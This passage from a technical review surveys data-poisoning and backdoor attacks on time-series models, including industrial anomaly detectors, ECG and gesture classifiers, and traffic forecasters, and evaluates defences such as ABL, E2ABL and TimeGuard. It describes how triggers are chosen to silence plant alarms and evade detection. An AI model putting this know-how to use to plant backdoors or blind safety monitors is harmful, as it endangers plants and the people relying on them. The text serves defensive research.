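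A real attacker would face further obstacles. The researchers assumed perfect knowledge of the detector, and their methods were too slow to use live. On artificial signals, the attacks often needed more poisoned data than there was original training data, and the first study found that the amount needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. Keeping a long clean history in every retraining should therefore help, though it also makes the detector slower to follow real changes. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) later extended the work.

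Adaptive thresholds could add a weakness. *iADCPS* (2025) describes a detector that keeps learning as a plant changes and resets its threshold from the distribution of its anomaly scores, without labelled attacks. The detector reached an F1 score of 93.1% on SWaT. An attacker who raised the scores slowly enough might also raise the threshold, although this would need testing.

### Detectors trained on contaminated records

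Training data can be contaminated by accident. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (August 2026) measured how detectors are affected when attack records end up in the normal training data. They trained 11 kinds of detector on SWaT and contaminated the training set in three ways: adding randomly chosen attack readings, adding the attack readings closest to the average normal state, or adding a little random noise to some normal readings. The added or altered readings amounted to 1% to 10% of the clean training set.

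The table gives the F1 score after clean training, the largest loss under any contamination, and the share of attack readings that the clean detector misses.

| Detector | What it checks | Clean F1 | Largest loss | Missed when clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | how well it rebuilds 30 readings in a row | 0.881 | 0.442 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor | how crowded the reading's neighbourhood is | 0.876 | 0.660 | 14% |
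| Angle-based | the angles to nearby training readings | 0.874 | 0.674 | 20% |
| Plain autoencoder | how well it rebuilds one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 | 20% |
| Nearest neighbour | the distance to the fifth-closest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 | 23% |
| One-class SVM | which side of a learned boundary it falls on | 0.814 | 0.068 | 29% |
| PCA | how well a few linear patterns rebuild it | 0.813 | 0.045 | 31% |
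| Histogram | how rare each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 | 34% |
| Cluster-based | the distance to large groups of readings | 0.754 | 0.182 | 39% |
| Isolation forest | how few random cuts separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 | 42% |
| Robust covariance | the distance from a trimmed average | 0.726 | 0.126 | 32% |

The detectors that compare a reading with its closest neighbours degraded most, and they did so with few attack readings. With random attack readings equal to 1% of the training set, the F1 score of the local outlier factor fell from 0.876 to 0.398 and that of the angle-based detector from 0.874 to 0.305. Once an attack reading is in the normal data, a similar reading has a close neighbour and looks ordinary. PCA and the isolation forest summarise the whole dataset, so a few bad readings change them little. Random noise had almost no effect on any detector, but Ozbek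 and colleagues tested only one small amount of it.

The most stable detectors were also mediocre to begin with. The isolation forest did not get worse, but it already missed 42% of attack readings. Ozbek and colleagues recommend PCA and the one-class SVM as the best compromise they tested, but both missed about 30%.

The experiment probably exaggerates the losses. It split the readings at random for ten of the detectors, so readings taken one second apart during the same attack could land in both the training and the test data. It kept the readings in order for the LSTM autoencoder, but the contamination came from a pool that appears to overlap the test period. An old attack of a different kind in the records would probably do less damage.

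A careful operator would also catch these failures before using the detector. Ozbek and colleagues set each threshold with clean, labelled data that includes attacks, and testing on the same data would reveal the collapse in F1 score. Few plants have such data, however. Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues found that operators rarely share recordings, and that papers proposing new detectors tested them on an average of only 1.3 datasets.

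The training data is hard to certify. It comes from archived sensor traces, engineers' workstations, alarm logs and operators' notes, and an error or intrusion at any of these points can change it. Someone may forget to mark an attack, mark the wrong hour, or merge a file that still contains one. Few people could find such a mistake by inspecting the data, because the only label for normal operation is that nobody reported a problem. If operators keep only data that raised no alarm, the new detector learns to treat anything the old one missed as normal.

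### A backdoor in a water-network detector

Walita and colleagues attacked an autoencoder trained on BATADAL, a public dataset modelled on a medium-sized water network with seven tanks and 11 pumps. Each row holds 43 sensor readings and actuator states. The detector learns from 48,107 normal rows, and the test data contain 14 attacks. The attacker could be an insider or the firm that trains the detector. This is a realistic concern because companies sell such detectors and must fit each one to the customer's plant.

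The trigger is a combination of pump and valve states that never occurs in normal operation. The attacker puts it into 2% to 20% of the training rows without changing the sensor readings, so the detector learns that this combination is normal beside many different readings. During the attack, the attacker changes the reported pump and valve states on their way to the detector, without needing to predict the sensor readings.

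Without a trigger, the clean detector flagged 58% of attack rows, averaged over the 14 attacks. With a randomly chosen combination as the trigger, the backdoored detectors flagged 45% to 48%. With a combination chosen by an optimisation method from earlier evasion research, the share fell to 19%. For four attacks where the clean detector flagged at least 93% of rows, the share fell to between 5% and 13%. For two others it fell only from 89% to 83% or 84%. When the attacker could change only the pumps and valves of a single controller, the detector flagged 52%, so the backdoor had little effect.

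The 19% is a best case. On a separate set of 1,000 attack rows, the detector flagged 30.3% with the optimised trigger at its best, but between 44% and 55% over ten repetitions with different random choices. Walita and colleagues also didn't try the triggers on a clean detector. The optimised trigger came from a method for evading detectors that have no backdoor, so it might have hidden some attacks from a clean detector.

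The poisoning also harmed ordinary performance, reducing the share of attack rows without a trigger that the detector caught from 59.7% to 46.5%. A customer with recorded attacks could notice that loss. Accuracy on the original test data fell only from 93.6% to 91.9%, but this understates the harm because about 87% of those rows are normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score about 87%.

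Ozbek and colleagues cite *Dynamic stealthy backdoor attack against anomaly detectors in industrial control systems*, published in *Information Sciences* in 2026. In backdoor research, "dynamic" usually means that the trigger varies from sample to sample, so a defender would not find it by searching for a single repeated pattern.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the detector

A silenced detector can damage a plant only if the attacker also causes a dangerous state or a real fault occurs while the trigger is present. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls suppressed fault alarms dangerous because the fault can then spread unnoticed. If the trigger is an unusual combination of pumps, it might also appear by accident, for instance during maintenance or an emergency, when a working detector matters most.

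A physical interlock can limit the damage without relying on the detector. In the tank example, a float switch at the top could cut power to the filling pump when the water reached it, whatever the level sensor or the autoencoder reported. The switch would prevent an overflow but not a slow loss of water quality. The cut-off also has to be independent of the pump's controller, because if it is software running on that controller, someone who takes over the controller can disable it.

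Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues describe a detector that looks for rules that always hold in normal operation, such as "if the inlet valve is open, the water is below its maximum level", and raises an alarm when one fails. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2025) work on the same kind of check in *Anomaly detection using invariant rules in Industrial Control Systems*. If software learns the rules from contaminated records, a single row with an open valve and a full tank could remove this rule, because the rule would then no longer always hold. Rules that engineers derive from the plant's design don't have this weakness.

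A simple rule would also catch Walita and colleagues' trigger by flagging any combination of pump and valve states that doesn't occur in the clean training data. The twelve states allow 4,096 combinations, of which only 88 occur in that data. The rule would raise false alarms when operators used a new combination. The list of allowed combinations would have to come from records made before the poisoning, or from the engineers.

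Rules fail when they rely only on the falsified sensor. If the level sensor in a full tank reports a low level, the rule about the inlet valve is still satisfied. Checking the level against the flow meters would help, unless the attacker falsifies those too. Kravchik and colleagues point out that spare sensors protect against faults better than against attackers, because they often share a location, physical protection and a supplier with the sensors they back up.

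Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues warn that automatically blocking suspicious traffic in a plant may do more harm than the suspected attack, so most detectors alert a person, who has to decide whether the alarm is real.

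## Whether defences built for images carry over

Someone who downloads an ECG classifier or trains a traffic forecaster on public data usually has only the model and the data to check for a backdoor. Nearly all the methods for checking them come from research on image classifiers. Some of these methods work on time-series classifiers, but most have almost no effect on forecasters.

### What the image defences rely on

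Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor by computing, for each class, the smallest single pattern that moves every input into that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the target label, and the pattern is probably close to the trigger. The defender can then train the model on inputs that carry the pattern but have their correct labels, so that the model unlearns its response to the pattern.

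Fine-pruning is based on the assumption that a trigger activates neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean data through the network, deletes the least active neurons, and briefly trains the rest on clean data to recover lost accuracy. Adversarial neuron pruning instead deletes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances chosen to cause harm.

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) works during training. Networks usually learn the link between a trigger and its target label quickly, so the loss on poisoned examples falls unusually fast. After some initial training, the defender sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, and later trains the network to get those examples wrong.

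STRIP checks each input to a deployed model by blending it with many clean ones and comparing the predictions. Blending normally changes a classifier's prediction, but a strong trigger keeps producing the target label, so STRIP flags inputs whose predictions hardly vary.

### Neural Cleanse and pruning on classifiers

Jiang and colleagues tested three of these defences against the attacks in their 2022 paper, using one type of network and 13 datasets. The table gives the range of reductions in attack success rate, in percentage points.

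| Defence | Spikes | Hum | TSBA, attacker trains | TSBA, victim trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse with unlearning | 42 to 62 | 25 to 42 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Fine-pruning | 38 to 55 | 59 to 74 | 2 to 4 | 3 to 8 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 44 to 62 | 62 to 77 | 5 to 9 | 6 to 9 |

Neural Cleanse almost eliminated the effect of the spikes, whose shape hardly varies between signals. It failed against TSBA, probably because no single pattern can represent triggers that differ from one signal to the next. The hum is also a fixed pattern, but it runs along the whole signal, while Neural Cleanse searches for a small trigger. After Neural Cleanse, the hum still worked on roughly 30% to 55% of inputs. Both pruning methods removed most of the hum's effect.

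Some of these reductions are implausibly large. On the recordings of kicks and punches, adversarial neuron pruning cut the success rate of the spikes at the start of the signal to 0%. The pruned classifier was nearly guessing, so it should have put many recordings into the target class by mistake. But the gap between the fixed triggers and TSBA is too wide for errors in these figures to explain.

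Jiang and colleagues say that TSBA's success rate stays above 80% under all three defences, which is true when the attacker trains the classifier. When the victim trains it, the rate on UWave was 72.5% before any defence and 64.4% after adversarial neuron pruning.

Later tests found fine-pruning much more effective against TSBA. Huang and colleagues also deleted 30% of the network, then retrained it on the training set for ten epochs. With a shared target label, TSBA's success rate fell from 95% to 53%, averaged over seven datasets, while clean accuracy fell from 76% to 66%. In a 2024 test by Jiang and colleagues, TSBA's success rate fell from 97% to 59% over three datasets, and clean accuracy fell by 24 points. The tests used different networks and poisoning rates, and neither later paper explains why the 2022 reductions were so small. A trigger that works on more than half of inputs is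 still a serious backdoor.

FreqBack held up better. Fine-pruning lowered its average success rate from 99% to 80% and its clean accuracy from 81% to 70%. Some of the remaining success may not come from the backdoor, because FreqBack's triggers resemble adversarial examples, and pruning doesn't remove a network's ordinary sensitivity to those.

Huang and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse against FreqBack on three datasets with at least four classes, because the method is unreliable with fewer. They loosened its thresholds because triggers in time series proved hard to reconstruct. Across 15 combinations of dataset and network, Neural Cleanse identified the right target label in three, the wrong one in three, and none in nine. In the three cases where the label was right, FreqBack still worked on 100%, 93% and 69% of inputs after unlearning. Against TSBA, Neural Cleanse identified the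 right label in four cases out of 15.

They then assumed a defender who knows how FreqBack works and adds a term to the search that pulls the reconstructed pattern towards the model's frequency heatmap. The method now identified the right label in 10 of 15 cases, but unlearning was still unreliable. The attack's success rate stayed above 90% in five of those 10 cases. In the one case where unlearning removed the backdoor completely, clean accuracy on UWave fell from 87.5% to 31.8%.

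Huang and colleagues conclude that FreqBack is robust even against this defender. That is fair if the goal is to repair the model, but a customer who learns that a model has a backdoor can refuse it. Ten detections out of 15 would be useful to that customer, provided the test seldom flags clean models. Huang and colleagues don't report how often it does, and their loosened thresholds make false positives more likely.

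### E2ABL: anti-backdoor learning for time series

Jiang and colleagues' 2024 defence, E2ABL (End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning), adds a second output branch to the early layers of the network. A trigger is easier to learn than the real task, so this shallow branch learns the trigger, while the main output at the end of the network learns to classify signals.

After two warm-up epochs, the method scores each training example by how fast its loss at the second branch has fallen:

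Δℓ = Σ (L_i − L_{i−1}) / (i − 1)², summed over epochs i = 2 to n

Here L_i is the example's loss in epoch i, and the division makes the earliest epochs count most. If the loss on a triggered heartbeat falls from 1.6 to 0.4 to 0.3, its score is −1.2 − 0.025, or about −1.23. An ordinary heartbeat whose loss falls from 1.6 to 1.2 to 0.9 scores −0.475.

The method trains the second branch on the 20% of examples with the steepest falls and the main output on the other 80%. It assumes the target label is the one that the second branch most often gives to the steepest 1%. It then relabels each of these examples with the main output's most likely class other than the target, and trains the main output on them too. The method repeats the sorting after every epoch, and the defender discards the second branch when training ends.

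The next table averages Jiang and colleagues' results over spoken digits, heartbeats and UWave gestures with 10% poisoning. The TimeTrojan figures are for its differential evolution variant. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model on a small clean set, then trains the backdoored model to imitate the copy's internal activations.

| Defence | TimeTrojan, success rate | TimeTrojan, clean accuracy | TSBA, success rate | TSBA, clean accuracy |
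|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 77.9% | 96.8% | 90.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 33.5% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 66.4% |
| Neural attention distillation | 18.8% | 71.0% | 50.4% | 74.3% |
| ABL | 3.1% | 87.0% | 16.8% | 85.2% |
| E2ABL | 1.6% | 90.0% | 13.4% | 88.5% |

Ordinary networks trained on unpoisoned data averaged 92.8% accuracy on these datasets, and networks trained with E2ABL on the same data averaged 92.7%. A cautious user could therefore apply E2ABL routinely, though it takes about a quarter more running time. Most of the protection comes from the original ABL idea. Compared with ABL, E2ABL lowered the attack success rate by a further 1.6 points and raised clean accuracy by 2.9 points across all the time-series tests.

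ABL probably works here because it detects triggers that are easy to learn, and TimeTrojan and TSBA build such triggers. An attacker could choose a trigger that the network learns more slowly, but that trigger would probably work less often.

E2ABL assumes that the attacker poisoned less than 20% of the data, so it should fail at the 50% poisoning rate that Huang and colleagues used. It also assumes a single target label, whereas an attack like Professor X has a trigger for every class. Nobody has tested it against FreqBack or against an attacker who designs triggers to evade it. Small sorting errors also weaken it. In tests on images, fewer than five poisoned examples among the supposedly clean ones noticeably raised the attack's success rate.

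For classifiers, whether image defences carry over therefore depends on who does the training. One defence removes most of the attack, with little downside, for people who train on a public dataset. Someone who receives a finished classifier can detect a fixed trigger but has no dependable way to remove a sample-specific one. None of these studies tested STRIP, so they provide no evidence on whether checking a classifier's inputs works.

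### Thirteen defences on forecasters

Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 classifier defences to forecasting and tested them on traffic, weather and transformer data. Some needed substantial changes. Methods that look for odd examples within a class could not be applied directly because forecasting data has no classes, so the researchers grouped training windows by the network's internal activations. They tried three settings for the number of groups and, for at least one of these methods, reported the best result, which favours the defence.

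They also needed a score that doesn't reward false wins, in which a defence raises the triggered error by ruining the forecaster. Their combined score is

score = ½ · [1 + max(0, 1 − P₀/P) − max(0, 1 − C₀/C)]

P₀ and C₀ are the triggered and clean errors without a defence, and P and C are the same errors with one. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The score moves towards 1 as the triggered error rises and towards 0 as the clean error rises.

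The second half of the formula matters for defences such as TED (topological evolution dynamics), which removes training windows whose nearest neighbours change oddly from one network layer to the next. Against BackTime on weather data, TED raised the triggered error from 15.9 to 24.4, an improvement, but it also raised the clean error from 10.8 to 14.7. The formula adds 1 − 15.9/24.4, or 0.35, for the first change and subtracts 1 − 10.8/14.7, or 0.27, for the second. The score is therefore (1 + 0.35 − 0.27)/2, or only about 0.54.

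The table below gives results on PEMS03 for the ten defences that act before, during or after training. The errors are for BackTime, and the last column gives the score against fixed random triggers.

| Defence | What it does | Clean error | Triggered error | Score, BackTime | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.6 | 14.2 | | |
| Spectral | removes windows with outlying activations | 18.7 | 15.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
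| TED | removes windows with odd neighbours | 18.6 | 14.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| TED++ | refines TED's neighbour test | 18.6 | 14.5 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| IMS | searches for triggers and masks what responds to them | 18.4 | 14.4 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| ABL | unlearns windows that the model fits early | 18.8 | 14.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| ESTI | sorts windows by loss and isolates suspects | 19.2 | 15.9 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning | trains further on clean windows | 18.9 | 18.2 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
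| Fine-pruning | prunes, then trains on clean windows | 18.7 | 19.7 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Neural attention distillation | imitates a copy trained on clean windows | 18.6 | 18.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| PDB | plants the defender's own backdoor | 19.0 | 22.4 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Sample filtering and trigger synthesis hardly helped. The loss-based methods, ABL and ESTI, averaged 0.497, slightly worse than no defence. The same ABL procedure had cut TSBA's success rate on classifiers to 17%.

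The methods that retrain on clean data helped somewhat. They used 5% of the training windows, which on PEMS03 is about 790 windows, or less than three days of traffic if they are consecutive. That is a small amount, but the defender has to know that the windows are clean.

PDB did best. The defender trains the forecaster to shift its forecast by a small, known amount when the input contains a trigger the defender has chosen. In use, the defender adds this trigger to every input and subtracts the shift from the output. Against BackTime, PDB multiplied the triggered error by 1.58 and raised the clean error by 7.7%. The test favoured PDB, however, because this version assumes the defender knows how long the attacker's trigger is. Nguyen and colleagues note that this assumption is unrealistic and that PDB does much worse without it.

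The averages don't show that fine-tuning failed on one of the three forecasters. It raised the triggered error under BackTime from 10.8 to 17.8 for FEDformer and from 9.1 to 13.3 for SimpleTM. For TimesNet, the remaining figures imply a rise only from 22.7 to 23.5, while the clean error rose from 19.5 to 23.0, so fine-tuning did more harm than good. The backdoor in TimesNet was already weaker, so there was less to remove. All the methods that use clean data did better on the weather data, where fine-pruning raised the triggered error from 15.9 to 48.3 and the clean error only from 10.8 to 11.5.

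The combined score also doesn't penalise a defence that ruins forecasts for triggered inputs, because its clean error comes only from inputs without a trigger. It rewards any increase in triggered error, although a repaired forecaster should go back to predicting real traffic. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on PEMS03, unpoisoned forecasters missed the target pattern by about 36, while SimpleTM with PDB missed it by 118 when the trigger was random. That forecaster no longer follows the attacker, but its forecasts for triggered inputs are probably far from the real traffic too.

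### Dilution and overlapping windows

Nguyen and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The first is that attackers poison only some channels, which may also hide BackTime from anomaly detectors. BackTime's standard trigger leaves about nine tenths of the values in an input genuine. Trigger synthesis also works less well, because searching every channel spreads the reconstructed pattern across all of them.

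The small share of altered values can't be the whole explanation, since a trigger in an image may cover an even smaller share of the pixels. But an image classifier makes one decision, which the trigger controls, while a forecaster makes a separate forecast for every channel, and most of those stay normal. The best evidence for dilution comes from Nguyen and colleagues' defence, TimeGuard, which examines each channel separately. When they applied it to whole windows instead, its score against random triggers fell from 0.87 to 0.48.

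The second cause explains why the loss-based methods failed. In a FEDformer trained on weather data with BackTime's poison, the loss on poisoned windows converged with the loss on clean ones within the first few epochs, so ABL had no early gap to use. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a forecaster, which fits continuous values instead of a single label, can reach a low loss on poisoned windows as easily as on clean ones. The windows also overlap, so many contain only fragments of the trigger or the target pattern and are hard to learn, which makes the two losses harder to tell apart. BackTime's limits on size may also contribute, since a target pattern that stays close to the last reading is easy to approximate early in training. The loss curves come from one forecaster and one dataset, but ABL and ESTI did poorly in most of the other tests too.

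### Checking inputs to a forecaster

The other three defences check each input as it arrives. TeCo, the best of them, corrupts the input in several ways, such as adding noise or smoothing it, and flags inputs that withstand some corruptions much better than others. Its area under the curve averaged 0.551 over the three datasets and two attacks, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. STRIP did worse. It assumes that an active backdoor keeps the output the same when the rest of the input changes, but BackTime's target pattern starts from the last untouched reading, so the forecast still changes with the input.

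The third method, IBD-PSC, rescales some of the network's internal values and flags inputs whose predictions barely change. Against random triggers it scored between 0.32 and 0.38, worse than guessing, because it tended to rate triggered inputs as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its output would give 0.62 to 0.68, better than TeCo, but a defender could not know in advance to do this. Against BackTime, the reversed score would be close to guessing on two of the three datasets.

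With the checks, inference took between 4 and about 100 times as long. Nguyen and colleagues consider this impractical for real-time systems, but the delay is tolerable for many forecasts and is a less serious problem than poor detection. STRIP, the slowest, took 278 seconds for 200 traffic inputs, or 1.4 seconds each, and a traffic forecast is due only every five minutes.

Among image defences adapted for forecasting models, only those that use trusted data are worth trying, and even these left much of the backdoor's effect in place and failed on one model. Operators who record their own signals may be able to set aside a few days of data that no outsider could have altered, but someone who downloaded both the dataset and the model usually can't.

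## Defences and trigger searches built for forecasting models

The adapted image defences that helped forecasting models most all needed trusted data. TimeGuard, which Nguyen and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, doesn't need trusted data, but the defender has to control the training. Someone who receives a trained model has to search it for a trigger instead. In 2025 the European Space Agency (ESA) ran a competition to test how well this can be done.

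### How TimeGuard chooses its training data

BackTime's standard attack on PEMS03 alters about 107 of the 358 road sensors. A defence that discards whole windows would also discard the 251 genuine channels in each one. TimeGuard makes a separate decision for each combination of window t and channel c. The decision m_{t,c} is 1 if the defender trusts that combination and 0 if not, and training minimises

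loss = Σ m_{t,c} · ℓ_{t,c} / Σ m_{t,c}

where ℓ_{t,c} is the error of the forecast for that channel in that window. The forecaster still reads every channel, including altered ones, but it learns to predict only the futures that the defender trusts.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the target pattern or the poisoned channels. The method has four steps:

1. Train a backward forecaster for 10 epochs on all the data. It has the same architecture as the real one, but it reads the future in reverse order and predicts the past. In each channel, select the 20% of windows on which it makes the smallest errors.
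2. For each window, measure the distance to the most similar windows in the same channel. Select the 20% with the largest distances.
3. Trust only the windows selected in both steps, and train the real forecaster on them for 10 epochs.
4. Train for another 90 epochs while widening the trusted pool from 20% to 50% of each channel's windows. At each update, shortlist the windows with the largest distances, then admit those on the shortlist that the forecaster predicts best.

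The shortlist contains 1.25 or 1.5 times as many windows as will be admitted. With the longer shortlist, a quarter of the windows cannot enter the pool, however well the forecaster predicts them, because they have the closest neighbours.

Stopping the pool at 50% leaves room to exclude the most harmful windows, those that connect the trigger to the target pattern. With 12 input steps and 12 output steps, each of BackTime's roughly 470 poisoned moments produces seven windows that contain the whole trigger and at least part of the pattern. That is at most about 3,300 of the 15,700 training windows, or 21% of a poisoned channel. The pool is still not perfectly clean, because many other windows contain fragments of the false data.

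The distance between two windows is 1 minus their correlation, so it ignores their level and scale. Suppose BackTime writes the same zigzag and cone into a road's counts twice, once when the road has 200 cars and once when it has 500. The two altered stretches have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. Two ordinary rush hours also resemble each other, but random variation usually keeps them further apart. Each time step τ in the window also has a weight:

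w_τ = exp(−(τ − L_in)² / 8)

L_in is the length of the input, so the weight is largest where the input ends and the forecast begins. It falls to 61% of its maximum two steps away and to 14% four steps away. This weighting suits BackTime, whose trigger ends at that point. The measure should be less sensitive to the delayed target patterns in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test it on them.

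Step 1 relies on a backward forecaster doing badly on poisoned windows. Nguyen and colleagues expect this because the attacker builds a link from the trigger to the false future, and they argue that the reverse link is weaker. This reasoning is doubtful for a fixed trigger, because if the same zigzag always comes before the same cone, a model can also learn to predict the zigzag from the cone.

### Why poisoned windows resemble each other

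Nguyen and colleagues explain the clustering with a simplified forecaster that finds the training inputs most like the new one and averages what followed them, giving closer matches more weight. A triggered input produces the attacker's pattern only if the poisoned examples dominate this average. Ordinary inputs far outnumber poisoned ones, so the poisoned ones must be much closer to the new input. The attacker wants the trigger to work at many different moments, so the poisoned inputs must also be close to one another.

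For this simplified forecaster, they prove an upper limit on the distance between the forecast and the target pattern, and the limit shrinks as the poisoned inputs become more alike. The proof shows that a tight cluster of poisoned inputs helps an attack succeed, but not that every successful attack needs one. A neural network may learn to respond only to the trigger, in which case the poisoned windows could differ widely outside the trigger.

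In experiments on weather data poisoned by BackTime, the altered windows had unusually close neighbours in the poisoned channels. BackTime computes a new trigger for each moment, but the triggers that Nguyen and colleagues plotted had similar shapes.

### What TimeGuard achieves

The table gives averages over three forecasters (FEDformer, SimpleTM and TimesNet). PDB was the strongest of the defences adapted from image models but, unlike TimeGuard, it needs clean data.

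| Data and attack | Clean error, no defence | Clean error, PDB | Clean error, TimeGuard | Triggered error, no defence | Triggered error, PDB | Triggered error, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03, BackTime | 17.6 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 14.2 | 22.4 | 39.3 |
| PEMS03, FreqBack | 17.6 | 19.5 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 26.0 | 57.8 |
| PEMS03, random trigger | 17.6 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 | 54.7 | 104.7 |
| PEMS03, BadTime | 21.7 | 21.7 | 19.3 | 20.9 | 37.9 | 38.1 |
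| Weather, BackTime | 10.8 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 15.9 | 56.4 | 66.5 |
| ETTm1, BackTime | 1.11 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.44 |

Under BackTime on PEMS03, TimeGuard raised the triggered error from 14.2 to 39.3 and the clean error only from 17.6 to 18.0. Lin and colleagues' unpoisoned forecasters missed the target pattern by about 36 on this dataset, so the defended forecaster's predictions seem no closer to that pattern than an unpoisoned one's would be. TimeGuard also worked on TimesNet, where fine-tuning had failed, raising the triggered error from 22.7 to 40.1.

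The much higher figure for the random trigger is less reassuring. As with PDB, a forecast that misses the target pattern by more than 100 is probably also far from the real traffic, so the attacker could still make the forecast badly wrong, though no longer choose its values.

Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones matter. When they judged whole windows instead of separate channels, the defence failed. The triggered error under BackTime was 14.9, almost the same as with no defence, and the clean error rose to 19.1. When they widened the pool without the distance shortlist, the triggered error was 22.9 and the clean error 20.1. Removing both starting tests made little difference, with a triggered error of 38.6 and a clean error of 18.3. On PEMS03, nearly all the protection comes from judging channels separately and from keeping out windows with close neighbours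 later in training, although Nguyen and colleagues call the starting tests critical.

They also designed an attack to evade TimeGuard. It is a version of BackTime whose triggers are trained both to be predictable from the target pattern and to make the poisoned windows less alike. Without a defence, it was slightly weaker than BackTime, with a triggered error of 15.3. Against TimeGuard it was stronger, with a triggered error of 30.6 compared with BackTime's 39.3. The defence still removed most of the attack's effect, but this was the first attempt to evade it, and a determined attacker might do better.

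An attacker could also choose a trigger and a target pattern that look like common stretches of real data. Nguyen and colleagues list this as a limitation, because TimeGuard would then either discard many ordinary windows or keep the poisoned ones. Their tests with Lin and colleagues' Manhattan triggers, which copy real stretches of data, came close to this case. TimeGuard still raised the triggered error on PEMS03 from 20.3 to 97.4, but the target pattern was an artificial cone, so the combination of trigger and target was still unusual.

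### Where TimeGuard does less well

On ETTm1, the electricity transformer dataset, TimeGuard barely beat PDB against the BackTime attack, with triggered errors of 1.44 and 1.42 and almost identical clean errors. Both defences raised the clean error by about 14%, well above the 5% limit that Nguyen and colleagues report for PEMS03. On FEDformer, PDB did better, with a triggered error of 1.72 against 1.30 for TimeGuard. Lin and colleagues' unpoisoned forecasters missed the target pattern by 2.58 on ETTm1, so much of the backdoor's effect may have survived both defences. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the weaker result, but they emphasise that TimeGuard achieved it without clean data, which is an advantage over PDB.

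The result was also close in the BadTime test, which Nguyen and colleagues report in an appendix. TimeGuard's triggered error was about the same as PDB's, but its clean error was lower. *BadTime* assumes that the attacker trains the forecaster, but to test the defences, Nguyen and colleagues poisoned the dataset with the finished trigger and did the training themselves. This left out an important part of the attack, because no training method can protect a customer whose supplier is the attacker.

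TimeGuard increases training time by 58% on PEMS03, from about 36 to 56 minutes, but adds no overhead when the forecaster is in use. The training overhead grows with the number of channels. On GBA, a traffic dataset with 2,352 channels, training took 3.5 times as long (6.2 hours instead of 1.8), while PDB added less than 10%. TimeGuard roughly doubled the average triggered error on GBA, from 35.0 to 67.7, but it also raised SimpleTM's clean error from 32.8 to 39.9, an increase that an operator would notice.

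An operator usually doesn't know whether the data is poisoned, so a defence's effect on accuracy with clean data matters too. On unpoisoned PEMS03 data, TimeGuard raised the average error from 17.6 to 17.9, compared with 19.0 for PDB. Nguyen and colleagues report a largest loss of 3.5%, but in their figures, FEDformer's error rose by 6.5%, from 15.7 to 16.7. TimesNet became slightly more accurate.

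### The Trojan Horse Hunt

Spacecraft forecasting models need regular updates, and the person who checks an updated model may not have the data it was trained on. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2025) write in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* that this can happen because the checker lacks permission to see the data, a subcontractor trained the model, or the training took place on board the spacecraft.

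The competition organisers also point out that a new response in the model is not necessarily an attack, since it may reflect a new sequence of commands or a change of mission phase. They therefore asked competitors to reconstruct each trigger's exact shape, so that an engineer could compare it with known events, instead of only reporting whether a model had a backdoor.

The competition ran from May to August 2025 on the data science contest site Kaggle, and 217 teams submitted entries. The data covered 14 years of three channels from a real ESA mission, averaged over 10-minute intervals. The forecasters used N-HiTS, an architecture that ESA is considering for operational use. Each forecaster read 400 time steps and predicted the next 400, or about 2.8 days.

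The organisers first trained one clean forecaster on all the data. To make each poisoned version, they continued training it on two recent stretches, each a thirtieth of the dataset. They left one stretch clean and added the same 75-step trigger to the other every 400 steps, about 60 times in all. Each trigger in an input window therefore had a copy 400 steps later in the future to be predicted, and the forecaster learned to repeat it:

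f_p(X + T) ≈ f_c(X) + T

Here f_p is the poisoned forecaster, f_c the clean one, X the input and T the trigger. The organisers checked that the clean forecaster did not react significantly to any of the triggers, a control that most attack papers lack. One of the 45 supposedly poisoned models had no backdoor.

The score is the average error in the reconstructed trigger, as a share of the true trigger's range:

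error = (1/225) Σ min(|y_i − ŷ_i| / range, 1)

The 225 values y_i are the true trigger's 75 steps in each of three channels, and ŷ_i is the reconstruction. Of the 30 cases that decided the final ranking, 17 had a trigger in only one channel, so a blank answer was right for two thirds of the values in those cases. This is why a blank answer scored as well as 0.173.

| Entry | Error | Time for all 45 models |
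|---|---|---|
| Blank answer | 0.173 | none |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Most copied public entry | 0.098 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
| Second place | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| Winner | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

The baseline, an adaptation of Neural Cleanse, searched for a pattern that strongly changed the forecast and reappeared in it. Only half of the teams beat the blank answer, and many of those that beat the baseline reused the same public entry. Kotowski and colleagues describe reconstructions with errors near 0.05 as clearly better than those with errors near 0.10. The most copied entry missed four triggers completely, while the winner's mistakes were mostly limited to the edges or small details of shape.

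### How the winner found the triggers

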